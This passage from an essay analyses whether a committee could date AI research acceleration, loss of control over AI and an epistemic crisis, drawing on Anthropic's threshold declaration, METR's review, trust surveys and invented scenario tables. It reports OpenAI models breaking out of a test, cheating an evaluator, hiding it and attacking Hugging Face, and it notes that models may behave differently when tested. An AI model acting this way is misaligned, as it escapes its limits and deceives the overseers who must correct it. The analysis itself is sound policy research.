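Anthropic has a more direct indicator of how much research AI does. In September it estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it would be more convincing if people had independently rated a sample of the work.

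Even if the 26 per cent figure is right, it doesn't directly show how much faster the company works. If Claude's share of the work used to take 26 per cent of everyone's time and now takes none, the company would work $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. The pace would double only if Claude also sped up the rest of the work, which it may well do.

Estimates of researchers' productivity have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gave a personal opinion on this figure, with which some colleagues disagree. If the code was of the same quality, standard economic models implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. But the policy distinguishes a doubling of productivity from a doubling of progress. Researchers who write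 code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for their experiments to run.

### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote there that it seemed plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

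METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR is right, because the uncertainty in these estimates is many times larger than 0.03, and "less than 2" was firmer than the evidence could support. Famine working groups seem to do something similar when they put an area at 15 per cent instead of 20. But a single figure just under a threshold doesn't prove bunching, and Anthropic had a reason to think its estimate was somewhat high.

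In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July, the report's cut-off date, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

By November, more people thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026) reached that conclusion on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

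### Declaring on the basis of a forecast

Anthropic based its decision on its "overall rate of progress" and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not say that it had observed a doubling. The day before, in the system card for Mythos 5.2 (the safety document published with a model), it had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

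The recession committee refuses to use forecasts, and the IPC labels its forecasts as projections. Anthropic's policy treats an expected doubling of the pace of progress the same as an observed one. This avoids waiting for proof that would come too late, but it makes the finding hard to check. The company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much it expected them to speed up progress, or when. If progress turns out to be only 1.5 times as fast in 2027, the forecast may have been wrong, or Anthropic may have slowed down because of it.

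Outsiders can't examine the forecasts either. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The material METR couldn't discuss included the forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

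This reason for redaction is serious, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help its competitors do the same, which is what the threshold is meant to guard against. It also suits a company with trade secrets to protect, and readers cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor. Showing the evidence to someone bound to secrecy would avoid most of the conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the US Congress should demand the full report.

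### What the declaration changed, and how late it was

The declaration seems to have had few immediate consequences. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. The policy's plans for a company at this threshold include recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. They also include ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether models are pursuing unintended goals, and risk reports with outside review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

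Anthropic completed at least one of the planned measures before it declared that it had met the threshold. It wanted its internal testers to become better at getting past its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on 6 October, five weeks before the declaration.

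A more drastic step followed on 30 November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The threshold addresses the same concern, but that doesn't establish that meeting it caused the pause. No rule ties the threshold to a pause in the way that a particular week's drought map triggers a payment to a rancher.

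How late the declaration was depends on when the speed-up began.

| Possible starting point | Date | Time until the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores begin to rise faster | Around October 2025 | About 13 months |
| Models that METR thinks may have crossed the threshold | 15 July 2026 | Just under 4 months |
| A doubling that Anthropic itself has observed | None announced | Early, if it is still to come |

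A 13-month lag would be longer than any of the recession committee's lags in declaring a peak since 1980, and a four-month lag would equal its shortest. The October date is probably too early for a threshold about automated research, given METR's view of what drove progress in late 2025. The July date is better, but most of the researchers closest to the evidence doubted that the company had crossed the threshold by then.

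Anthropic also took all four steps that the fishing port divided among different people. It collected most of the data, judged whether they met the criteria, made the announcement and decided what to do next. METR checked the judgment but had no power over the other steps. A company in this position has a reason to delay the announcement, since admitting to a dangerous pace may oblige it to slow down. The share sale may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose the danger, because investors can sue a company for leaving known risks out of its filing.

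### Incidents and speed limits

Anthropic can rewrite its own threshold, whereas a legal definition would be harder for a company to change. Rules such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI address loss of control by requiring developers to report incidents. Incident reporting works best for events with a specific time and place, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. A doubling in the pace of research is hard to describe as an incident, even if it makes such events more likely.

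Suppose people at a company check 90 per cent of the code changes that its AI systems make in January, and the share falls by 5 points every month, to 35 per cent in December. If the law counts a loss of control only when it injures somebody, the company may have nothing to report all year. If the law covers any condition in which people can no longer reliably correct the systems, the decline could eventually qualify, but no month is clearly the first in which it does. A deadline of two weeks after discovery would then start whenever the company chose to recognise the problem. A rule that required a report once the share fell below half would give a definite month, October, but the threshold would be arbitrary.

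In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build ever better successors largely by themselves. A speed limit could apply before any incident had happened, but someone would have to measure the speed. Defensible estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company facing a legal limit of 2 could choose a method that kept it within the law.

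Legislators could prevent that by fixing the index, the baseline and the method in advance and having someone outside the company do the calculation. They would also have to decide which models count. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so a limit based only on released models would miss part of the acceleration.

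## Could a committee date a loss of control over AI?

Anthropic's threshold measures the pace of AI research, not whether people control the resulting systems. The pace could double while people could still correct and stop every system the research produced. People could also lose control of systems that had stopped improving, by handing them more and more decisions. The evidence needed to date a loss of control depends on how it happens.

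### A sudden break or a slow transfer

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. In the "decisive" one, an AI system far more capable than people causes an abrupt disaster that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The system could do this without malice, by pursuing a badly chosen goal and avoiding being switched off, which helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, calls such a catastrophe "a single decisive event".

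The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out a slower alternative in 2019, in *What failure looks like*. Machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, which isn't the same as preventing crime. For a while people notice the difference and correct the measures. As the systems grow more complex, correcting the measures takes more automation, which is itself aimed at something easy to measure. Christiano expected well-informed people to disagree sincerely about whether things were going badly, because many of them really would be getting richer. There might never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

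Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* why nobody would have to intend a loss of control. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by oil revenue has less need to listen to its citizens, and the same could be true of one funded by taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep a good income but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when people struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment could come with fast growth, low crime and efficient public services, so a recession committee would see only a healthy expansion.

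In Kasirzadeh's second hypothesis, the "accumulative" one, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until some shock causes a collapse. Similarly, in the second part of Christiano's essay, society comes to depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together, and a war or a cyberattack then sets off the failure. The collapse would be easy to date, but it would be more useful to date the earlier point when recovery stopped being possible.

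Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts of slow decline by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse. The societies they describe slide towards disaster without strikes, mass movements or serious political conflict, which would be very unusual in the history of technology. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't. Jedlička is probably right that people would fight back, which makes a smooth decline less likely. A decline could still happen, and one that stops, reverses and resumes would be even harder to date. A commenter on Christiano's essay worried instead that its wording hides how the story could end, with AI systems commanding armies that people can't defeat.

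A committee would be needed to date a loss of control over AI only if the loss were slow. Investigators can date a sudden event from computer records, without weighing one indicator against another. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider the incident the first real-world case of loss of control. If a sudden event ended human control everywhere, nobody would be able to use the date.

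A slow transfer of control to AI leaves no record of exactly when it happened. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it. Somebody would have to choose a month or year to date it, as economists do for recessions.

### What the committee would need

A committee would need a definition of loss of control, and the official ones conflict. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, in its press release on the Hugging Face attack, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by independent experts, adds the condition that there is no clear path to regaining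 control.

The difference between the definitions already matters. OpenAI's agents arguably met the first definition for part of the summer, but not the second, because people stopped them. A committee could have announced a short loss of control at one company only if it used the first definition.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, reviewed many more definitions and found no consensus. They instead propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as when humanity dies out. These degrees would help classify incidents, but the scheme leaves out gradual disempowerment, the case that would be hardest to date, because it is so uncertain.

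A slow loss of control is probably best defined as a condition in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the AI systems that matter to them. This definition covers society as a whole instead of a single system, doesn't require proof that the loss is permanent, and indicates what to measure.

| Candidate series | Possible measure | Measured today? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Share of contested automated decisions that people manage to undo | Apparently no regular public series |
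| Correction and shutdown | Share of attempts to correct or stop a system that succeed | In research tests, not routinely across systems in use |
| Working without AI | Share of essential services that could run for a month without it | Apparently no regular public series |
| Incidents | Reports of systems escaping control or ignoring instructions | Yes, monthly |
| Labour's share of output | Wages and other pay as a share of GDP | Yes, but AI's share is not measured separately |

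Reversal may be the most important of these. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, that once people have delegated work to billions of AI systems, they will eventually be unable to roll back the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting AI systems as people, will oppose doing so. People could keep all their formal powers over these systems and still be unable to use them.

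The Loss of Control Observatory's incident count is the only series here designed to track loss of control, but it is a poor basis for dating it. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. The project relies on people posting about incidents on X, and most of the year's cases came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye (2026). The observatory thinks it misses many incidents.

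If people reported a constant share of incidents, the undercount would do little harm, because a committee dating a crisis looks mostly for changes. But that share probably varies a lot. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, users who read about it may have become more likely to notice and post about odd behaviour, much as Missouri's drought reports jumped after a publicity campaign. The count also depends on how many AI systems are in use. If that number doubles and each system misbehaves as often as before, the count doubles even though no system has become harder to control.

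Even with good data series, the committee would need a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues list many possible measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but leave it to future research to find the point at which human influence is critically weak. Kasirzadeh also leaves thresholds to other work and suggests updating them regularly, which would create the same moving-baseline problem that the drought map has. The two-regime test that economists use for recessions can't supply a threshold either, because it needs data from both regimes.

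### One country, two onset dates

Suppose an imaginary country starts collecting the first three series in 2030. All the figures below are invented.

| Year | Contested decisions that people can undo | Attempts to correct or stop a system that succeed | Essential services that can run without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 95% | 98% | 90% |
| 2032 | 92% | 97% | 73% |
| 2034 | 86% | 96% | 54% |
| 2035 | 81% | 95% | 46% |
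| 2037 | 68% | 90% | 33% |
| 2039 | 52% | 74% | 24% |
| 2040 | 45% | 61% | 21% |

Half the committee wants to date the onset to 2035, the first year in which any series falls below 50 per cent. They argue that control is only as strong as its weakest part, and that an off switch is little use if pressing it would close the hospitals.

The other half wants at least two of the three series to fall below 50 per cent, for the same reason that a recession has to spread beyond one industry. That puts their date at 2040. They point out that in 2035 engineers could still correct or stop a system 95 per cent of the time, and that a country can be unable to run without electricity and still control its power stations.

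Both rules use the same data and threshold, but their dates are five years apart. Better measurement would hardly help, since a recount that lowered the 2039 figure for contested decisions from 52 to 49 per cent would move the second date by only one year. The disagreement is about whether extreme dependence amounts to a loss of control. If the committee instead dated the start of the decline, as the recession committee does, it could choose 2030, when almost everything still worked.

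The announcements would come even later. Suppose the figures take a year to appear, and the committee waits for a second year below the threshold in case the first was a fluke. If the decline continues, the committee would make its announcement in 2037 under the first rule and in 2042 under the second. People could still undo two-thirds of contested decisions in 2037 but fewer than half by 2042, so the second announcement might come too late to be much use.

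Publishing both dates would be better than choosing one. The committee could define one phase for severe dependence, which the country enters in 2035, and a worse one for weakening control, which it enters in 2040. It could then issue the first warning without settling what "loss of control" means. Governments would still have to decide which phase calls for action, and they might well wait for the second.

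### No past cases

The recession committee could compare the slump of 2001 with six earlier ones, but no society has gradually lost control of its AI systems. Nobody therefore knows how the series would behave before such a loss, or whether 50 per cent is close to the right threshold.

The problem is smaller for the milder phases. The IPC has classified very few famines, but its working groups have made thousands of assessments around the line between Phases 2 and 3. A committee on AI could similarly gain experience with minor failures and check how often they led to more serious ones.

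*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) already proposes a graded scale of this kind, with six levels. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a private think tank, published the paper.

| Level | Main sign |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs anywhere |
| 1 | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across many uses |
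| 4 | Widespread incidents, concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail fundamentally, with harm on a large scale |

The most important line runs between Levels 3 and 4. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* explains that it depends on whether people could still, in theory, reverse the situation. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level. Six months later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2.

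That is a sensible reading, since the incidents were isolated and people stopped them. But the scale mixes how common incidents are with how severe they are. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in the summary of its report on the attack, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of two companies' systems. Concealment and measurable harm are both signs of Level 4, so a careful reader could have rated the Hugging Face attack two levels higher. The institute could avoid this by rating frequency, severity and reversibility separately.

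Christiano warned that if people deal well with small failures, they may get no medium-sized ones to learn from. The committee would therefore have to set the upper thresholds by educated guesses, and it should say so openly.

### Private data and systems that recognise tests

AI companies hold much of the evidence, and they usually interpret it first. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that OpenAI initially understood the attack mainly as a security issue. The company later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones that conflicted with what people wanted, to solve hard tasks. An outside body that counted only loss-of-control incidents might have missed the case at first, because the company that knew most about it had classified it mainly as a security issue.

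RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting and set up disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. These measures suit incidents better than slow trends, because an employee can report a break-in more easily than a gradual change in who makes the decisions.

For a slow loss, though, data is also available outside AI companies. Hospitals, banks and ministries know whether their staff can overturn an automated decision or work for a month without AI. A government could start collecting this information from its own departments without any AI company's permission. It might not want to publish the results, a problem that also arises in famine classification, but outsiders could run similar surveys of patients, customers and benefit claimants.

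A harder problem is that AI systems may behave differently in tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. A system that obeys every shutdown order in a drill may be reliably obedient, or it may have recognised the drill, so a successful drill is much weaker evidence than a failed one.

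The committee can reduce this problem by relying on ordinary work instead of special tests. For example, if a ministry's staff correct its AI systems 1,000 times a month, the ministry can record how many corrections take effect and last. The third series avoids most of the problem because it measures whether people and institutions can manage without the systems. None of this would reveal a system that behaved well in every routine case and failed only in a crisis. A committee that watches slow trends would probably miss such a sudden failure.

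### A committee that depends on AI

A committee with thousands of reports to read would be tempted to let AI systems summarise them, but those systems might themselves be seeking influence. Christiano's essay argues that catching such systems requires checks more capable than they are. If the systems are more sophisticated than people, the checks must be automated too, which exposes them to the same pressures to seek influence.

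The best protection is to keep the evidence simple. The recession committee relies mainly on six monthly series, which a few people can plot and debate without help. An AI committee could use about as many and have people recount a random sample of the underlying cases by hand every year. If it could no longer arrange this recount, it would have failed its own version of the third series and should say so publicly.

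A committee could date a loss of control over AI only while people can still check the raw records. If AI systems compile a ministry's log of corrections, honest calculations from it prove little, so inspectors would also have to visit offices and talk to the people whose decisions were in dispute. These checks become harder as the ministry depends more on AI, so the committee's later findings would deserve less trust than its early ones.

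### When recovery may never come

The recession committee can wait until it is confident because the economy recovers whether or not anyone has announced a recession. A committee that waited for the same confidence before dating a loss of control over AI might announce it when nobody could respond. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, warns more generally that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

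A body in this position should accept more false alarms. If the fishing port accepted a false alarm every five years instead of every 83, it would detect a drop of half a standard deviation after about 12 months on average instead of 31, according to a standard approximation. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alarm triggers. An alarm that leads to inspections and extra drills could be wrong every few years without much harm, but one that shuts down hospital software could not. Stix and colleagues also worry about the suspicion that loss of control is a remote and speculative threat, and frequent false alarms would strengthen that suspicion.

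Warnings before onset would help more than dating the onset faster. A committee on AI could issue projections and statements of risk, as the IPC does for famine. In the imaginary country, the share of services that could run without AI fell by 17 points between 2030 and 2032 and by another 19 points by 2034. By early 2035 the committee could have projected that the share would soon drop below half.

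Such a warning might change what it describes. Jedlička gives the standard example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. A warning about dependence on AI could push hospitals to retrain their staff, and the series would then recover and make the warning look mistaken. The warning could also persuade people that control was already lost. Famine forecasters face the same difficulty, and like them the committee should specify what it expects with and without action.

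### Which existing body could do it?

| Body | Main task | Evidence it can use | Power to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess existing research on AI | Published work and voluntary disclosures | Can publish findings, with no explicit power to declare |
| International AI Safety Report | Review the scientific evidence | Mostly published research | None explicit |
| UK AI Security Institute | Study and test advanced AI | Its own tests, and monitoring it funds | Can publish findings, but belongs to a ministry |
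| Institute for Security and Technology | Private policy research | Public reports | Assigns levels on its own authority |

The UN panel comes closest to an international dating committee. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the General Assembly resolution that created it, provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or organisation. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review their findings. Their reports must be "non-prescriptive", but they should still be able to name a date, since that is a finding and not a recommendation.

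The panel can also work fast. It published its report on the Hugging Face attack two months after OpenAI said its models were responsible, whereas the recession committee has never announced a peak in under four months. But the panel was examining a known event, using the companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR. The resolution gives it no right to demand data, and since its job is to assess existing research, somebody else would have to collect the series first.

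The panel's mandate is also limited to non-military uses of AI, so it could not examine the armed forces, where a loss of control might matter most. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments stay answerable to people partly because soldiers and police can refuse orders. In one of Christiano's scenarios, military leaders issue an order and find it ignored.

Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* notes that more than 30 nations back the International AI Safety Report and that the UK's AI Security Institute publishes it. But a large annual review is slow to register change. In February the report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. The most serious incident to date became public over the summer, yet in August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still cited that judgement.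 The judgement may still have been right by the report's strict definition, but a dating body would have had to check it again.

National institutes are better able to gather their own evidence. The UK's institute reported in December 2025 that some of the capabilities AI models would need to evade human control were improving, according to the House of Lords Library. However, the institute is part of a government department, and a government that has promoted AI for years may not want it to announce that the country has become too dependent on AI. The White House's attempt in 2004 to redate a recession shows how little people may trust an official date that benefits the government.

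A private body might therefore be the best place to start, as the NBER was for recessions. IST already assigns levels, but so far it has rated incidents, not trends, and it lacks public statistics like those the NBER could draw on. Collecting such statistics is urgent even if nobody needs to date a loss of control for years, because a series that begins after control has weakened won't include a normal period for comparison.

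Agreement between countries will be harder to get. The UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a good argument for an international body. But the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, objected to the panel. According to the Inquirer, its representative said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. Without American cooperation, the panel could still date a loss of control from surveys of hospitals and ministries elsewhere, but it would see only the records that the leading companies chose to disclose.

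## Could a committee date an epistemic crisis?

People use "epistemic crisis" to mean widespread false beliefs, low trust, or the loss of a society's ways of settling disputes. The third is the condition worth dating, because a society in that state can no longer reliably form shared, accurate beliefs about matters it must decide. False beliefs and low trust are common even in societies that work well enough. Suppose a town disagrees about whether its bridge is safe. If most residents are simply wrong, an inspection would correct them. If they distrust the council's engineer, they may hire another, whose report settles the matter. The town is in much worse trouble if each side has its own engineer and there is no test whose result both would accept.

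Researchers usually define the healthy state rather than the crisis. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls it epistemic security, a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that supply it with reliable information. A January 2026 report by the think tank Demos and the Alan Turing Institute describes it as a collective ability to "yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". GFMD's *Epistemic security* distinguishes it from the quality of the content in circulation. A country with a lot of unreliable content could still be secure if its courts, laboratories and newsrooms kept sorting the reliable from the unreliable.

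In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, Seger (2023) says that the level of epistemic security a society needs depends on the dangers it faces, and thinks this level is rising. This makes a crisis harder to date, because a country could enter one without any decline in its indicators. Suppose a government can persuade 70 per cent of people to follow sound medical advice within a month. That is enough to stop an epidemic that requires 60 per cent compliance, but not one that requires 85 per cent.

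People who agree that there has been a decline may still disagree about when it started. In *Network Propaganda* (2018), Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts analysed millions of news stories from around the 2016 US election. They found that right-wing outlets formed a largely separate network, which kept repeating stories after others had shown them to be false. The rest of the media still checked one another. They blamed decades of talk radio and cable television more than social media. A committee that agreed with them might date the onset to the 1990s, while one that blamed chatbots would date it no earlier than ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

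### Trust, and whether sources deserve it

Trust surveys are the longest series available. *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (Axios, 2025) reports that the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell in Gallup polls from 68 per cent in 1972 to a record low of 28 per cent in 2025. Most of that decline came before ChatGPT. A committee that had declared a crisis based on the 2025 figure would have had to defend its decision a year later, when trust rose to 33 per cent overall and from 8 to 22 per cent among Republicans, according to *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026).

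Trust in government information depends heavily on who is in power. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre, asked Americans whether they had at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with at least that much trust rose from 26 to 49 per cent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 per cent among Democrats. The simple average of the two parties fell only from 49 to 45 per cent, so a committee watching the average would miss nearly all of the change within each party.

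Falling trust can also be the right response to worse sources. The table follows imaginary readers over three years. Average trust is the share of all stories they believe.

| Year | Stories that are true | True stories readers believe | False stories readers believe | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

In year 2 the news becomes much less accurate, and trust falls because readers can still spot falsehoods as well as before. In year 3 they lose that ability altogether, and trust rises. A committee would therefore need to measure the gap between belief in true stories and belief in false ones, which a question about trust in "the media" doesn't capture.

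### Agreement on checkable facts

Pollsters could ask people about facts that anyone can check, and track how often opposing groups give the same answer. But people don't always answer such questions sincerely. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds there and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which photograph had more people in it. The answer was obvious, but 15 per cent of Trump's voters chose the emptier one, compared with 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's. Many of the 15 per cent were probably showing support for their side. John Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that small payments for correct answers sharply narrowed the gap between the parties on factual questions. Growing disagreement is a bad sign mainly if it persists when people have a reason to answer honestly.

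Growing agreement isn't necessarily good news either, since people can agree on something false. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that most American adults think they are seeing more falsehoods online as AI content spreads. The researchers then checked samples of English web pages newly published between August 2022 and May 2025, and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false statements. With only about 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a small increase. The respondents may also have been thinking of videos and social media, which the samples didn't cover. Still, a committee that relied on the public's impression would have found little support for it in these web pages.

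### How much of the web is machine-made

In August 2026, about 24 per cent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an essay from the Pew Research Center, put the figure for July at 10 per cent. Both teams used the same web archive and the same main detector, Open Pangram. Pew counted only pages in English, but that doesn't explain the difference, because Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages is even higher, at 33 per cent.

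One important difference is that Pew counted the pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes. Let $s$ be the share of AI pages that a detector catches and $f$ the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. If the true share of AI pages is $p$, the detector flags a share $F = sp + f(1-p)$, so

$$p = \frac{F - f}{s - f}.$$

In Pew's data the detector flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT, so $f$ is probably close to 1 per cent. With that $f$, a flagged share of 10 per cent now would mean a true share of about 10 per cent if the detector catches nine in ten AI pages, but 31 per cent if it catches only three in ten. The teams also used different criteria. Pew looked for pages that AI had written or substantially edited, and Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages.

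It matters just as much whether the committee tracks new pages or the whole web. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI had written or helped to write roughly 35 per cent of newly published websites by mid-2025. Pew found a similar share, over a third, among pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, about 10 to 15 per cent of each sample. A committee with a threshold of one-third would already have declared a crisis if it tracked new pages, but not if it tracked the whole web.

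Neither series seems a good trigger for declaring a crisis. The share of machine-made text does not measure whether the text is true or whether anyone reads it. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages on the web's most obscure sites, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6 per cent of pages on the most central sites and about 6 per cent on .gov and .edu sites. A dog-walking service that uses a chatbot to write its website does not threaten public knowledge. A better reason for concern is that Dolezal and colleagues found AI-written sites 33 per cent more similar to one another, on their measure, than other sites were. The range of views online may therefore be narrowing even if accuracy is not falling.

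### Telling the difference, and settling the argument

People are often bad at recognising AI-made content. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies, 17 of which did not establish with confidence that people did better than chance. But results vary widely. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites one study in which about 50,000 people judged images and were right three times out of four, and another in which people judging faces scored 48 per cent, or 59 per cent after some training. *Is this real?* found that people were rather good at spotting deepfake videos, and better than the algorithms it tested.

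These scores depend so much on the test that a trend in them would be hard to interpret. If researchers keep using the same images, the test will no longer resemble what people see online. If they use the latest images, scores may fall because the generators have improved, even though the public is just as alert. Suspicion also affects the scores. In a study covered by the review, people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had no warning.

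A score of 50 per cent would mean that people can no longer rely on looking alone, as is already the case with many things. Hardly anyone can tell a real pill from a good fake by eye, so pharmacies rely on records of where the pills came from. People can also pool what they know. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) looks at a Reddit forum where users examine suspect media together. Laboratory tests of people working alone leave out this kind of collaboration.

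The most direct indicator would be whether disputes get settled. Visokay and colleagues describe a small dispute that had not been settled. In October 2026, days after the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing was chosen, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story as AI-generated. The author denied using AI. The organisers put the story under review, and weeks of argument could easily follow, because a detector's score isn't proof and a writer can't easily prove they didn't use AI.

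Elections matter far more. In AP-NORC's survey, 34 per cent of Americans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in government certification of the 2026 midterm results, 33 per cent had moderate trust, and 32 per cent had little or none. A committee would learn more from behaviour than from surveys. It could track how often losing candidates accept certified results, for example, and how long disputes over facts continue after courts rule on them. Nobody seems to publish such data regularly. Acceptance might also fall because officials are making more mistakes, so the committee would need audits too. If hand recounts kept confirming the results while fewer losers accepted them, the problem would be how the country settles disputes rather than how it counts votes.

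### The case against alarm

Sceptics think much of the fear about misinformation goes beyond the evidence. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up about 0.15 per cent of Americans' daily media diet. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1 per cent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 election. These users often seek out stories that suit what they already believe, so the stories may change few minds. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* points out that good information is also very easy to publish and find, but adds that this helps only if people respond to it.

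New media have caused similar fears before. A committee that dated epistemic crises from press reports could have declared one in October 1938, when American newspapers reported that a radio play about a Martian invasion had sent the country into a panic. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that the panic was largely a myth, spread by newspapers that were losing advertising to radio. A ratings service telephoned 5,000 households that night, and only 2 per cent were listening to the play.

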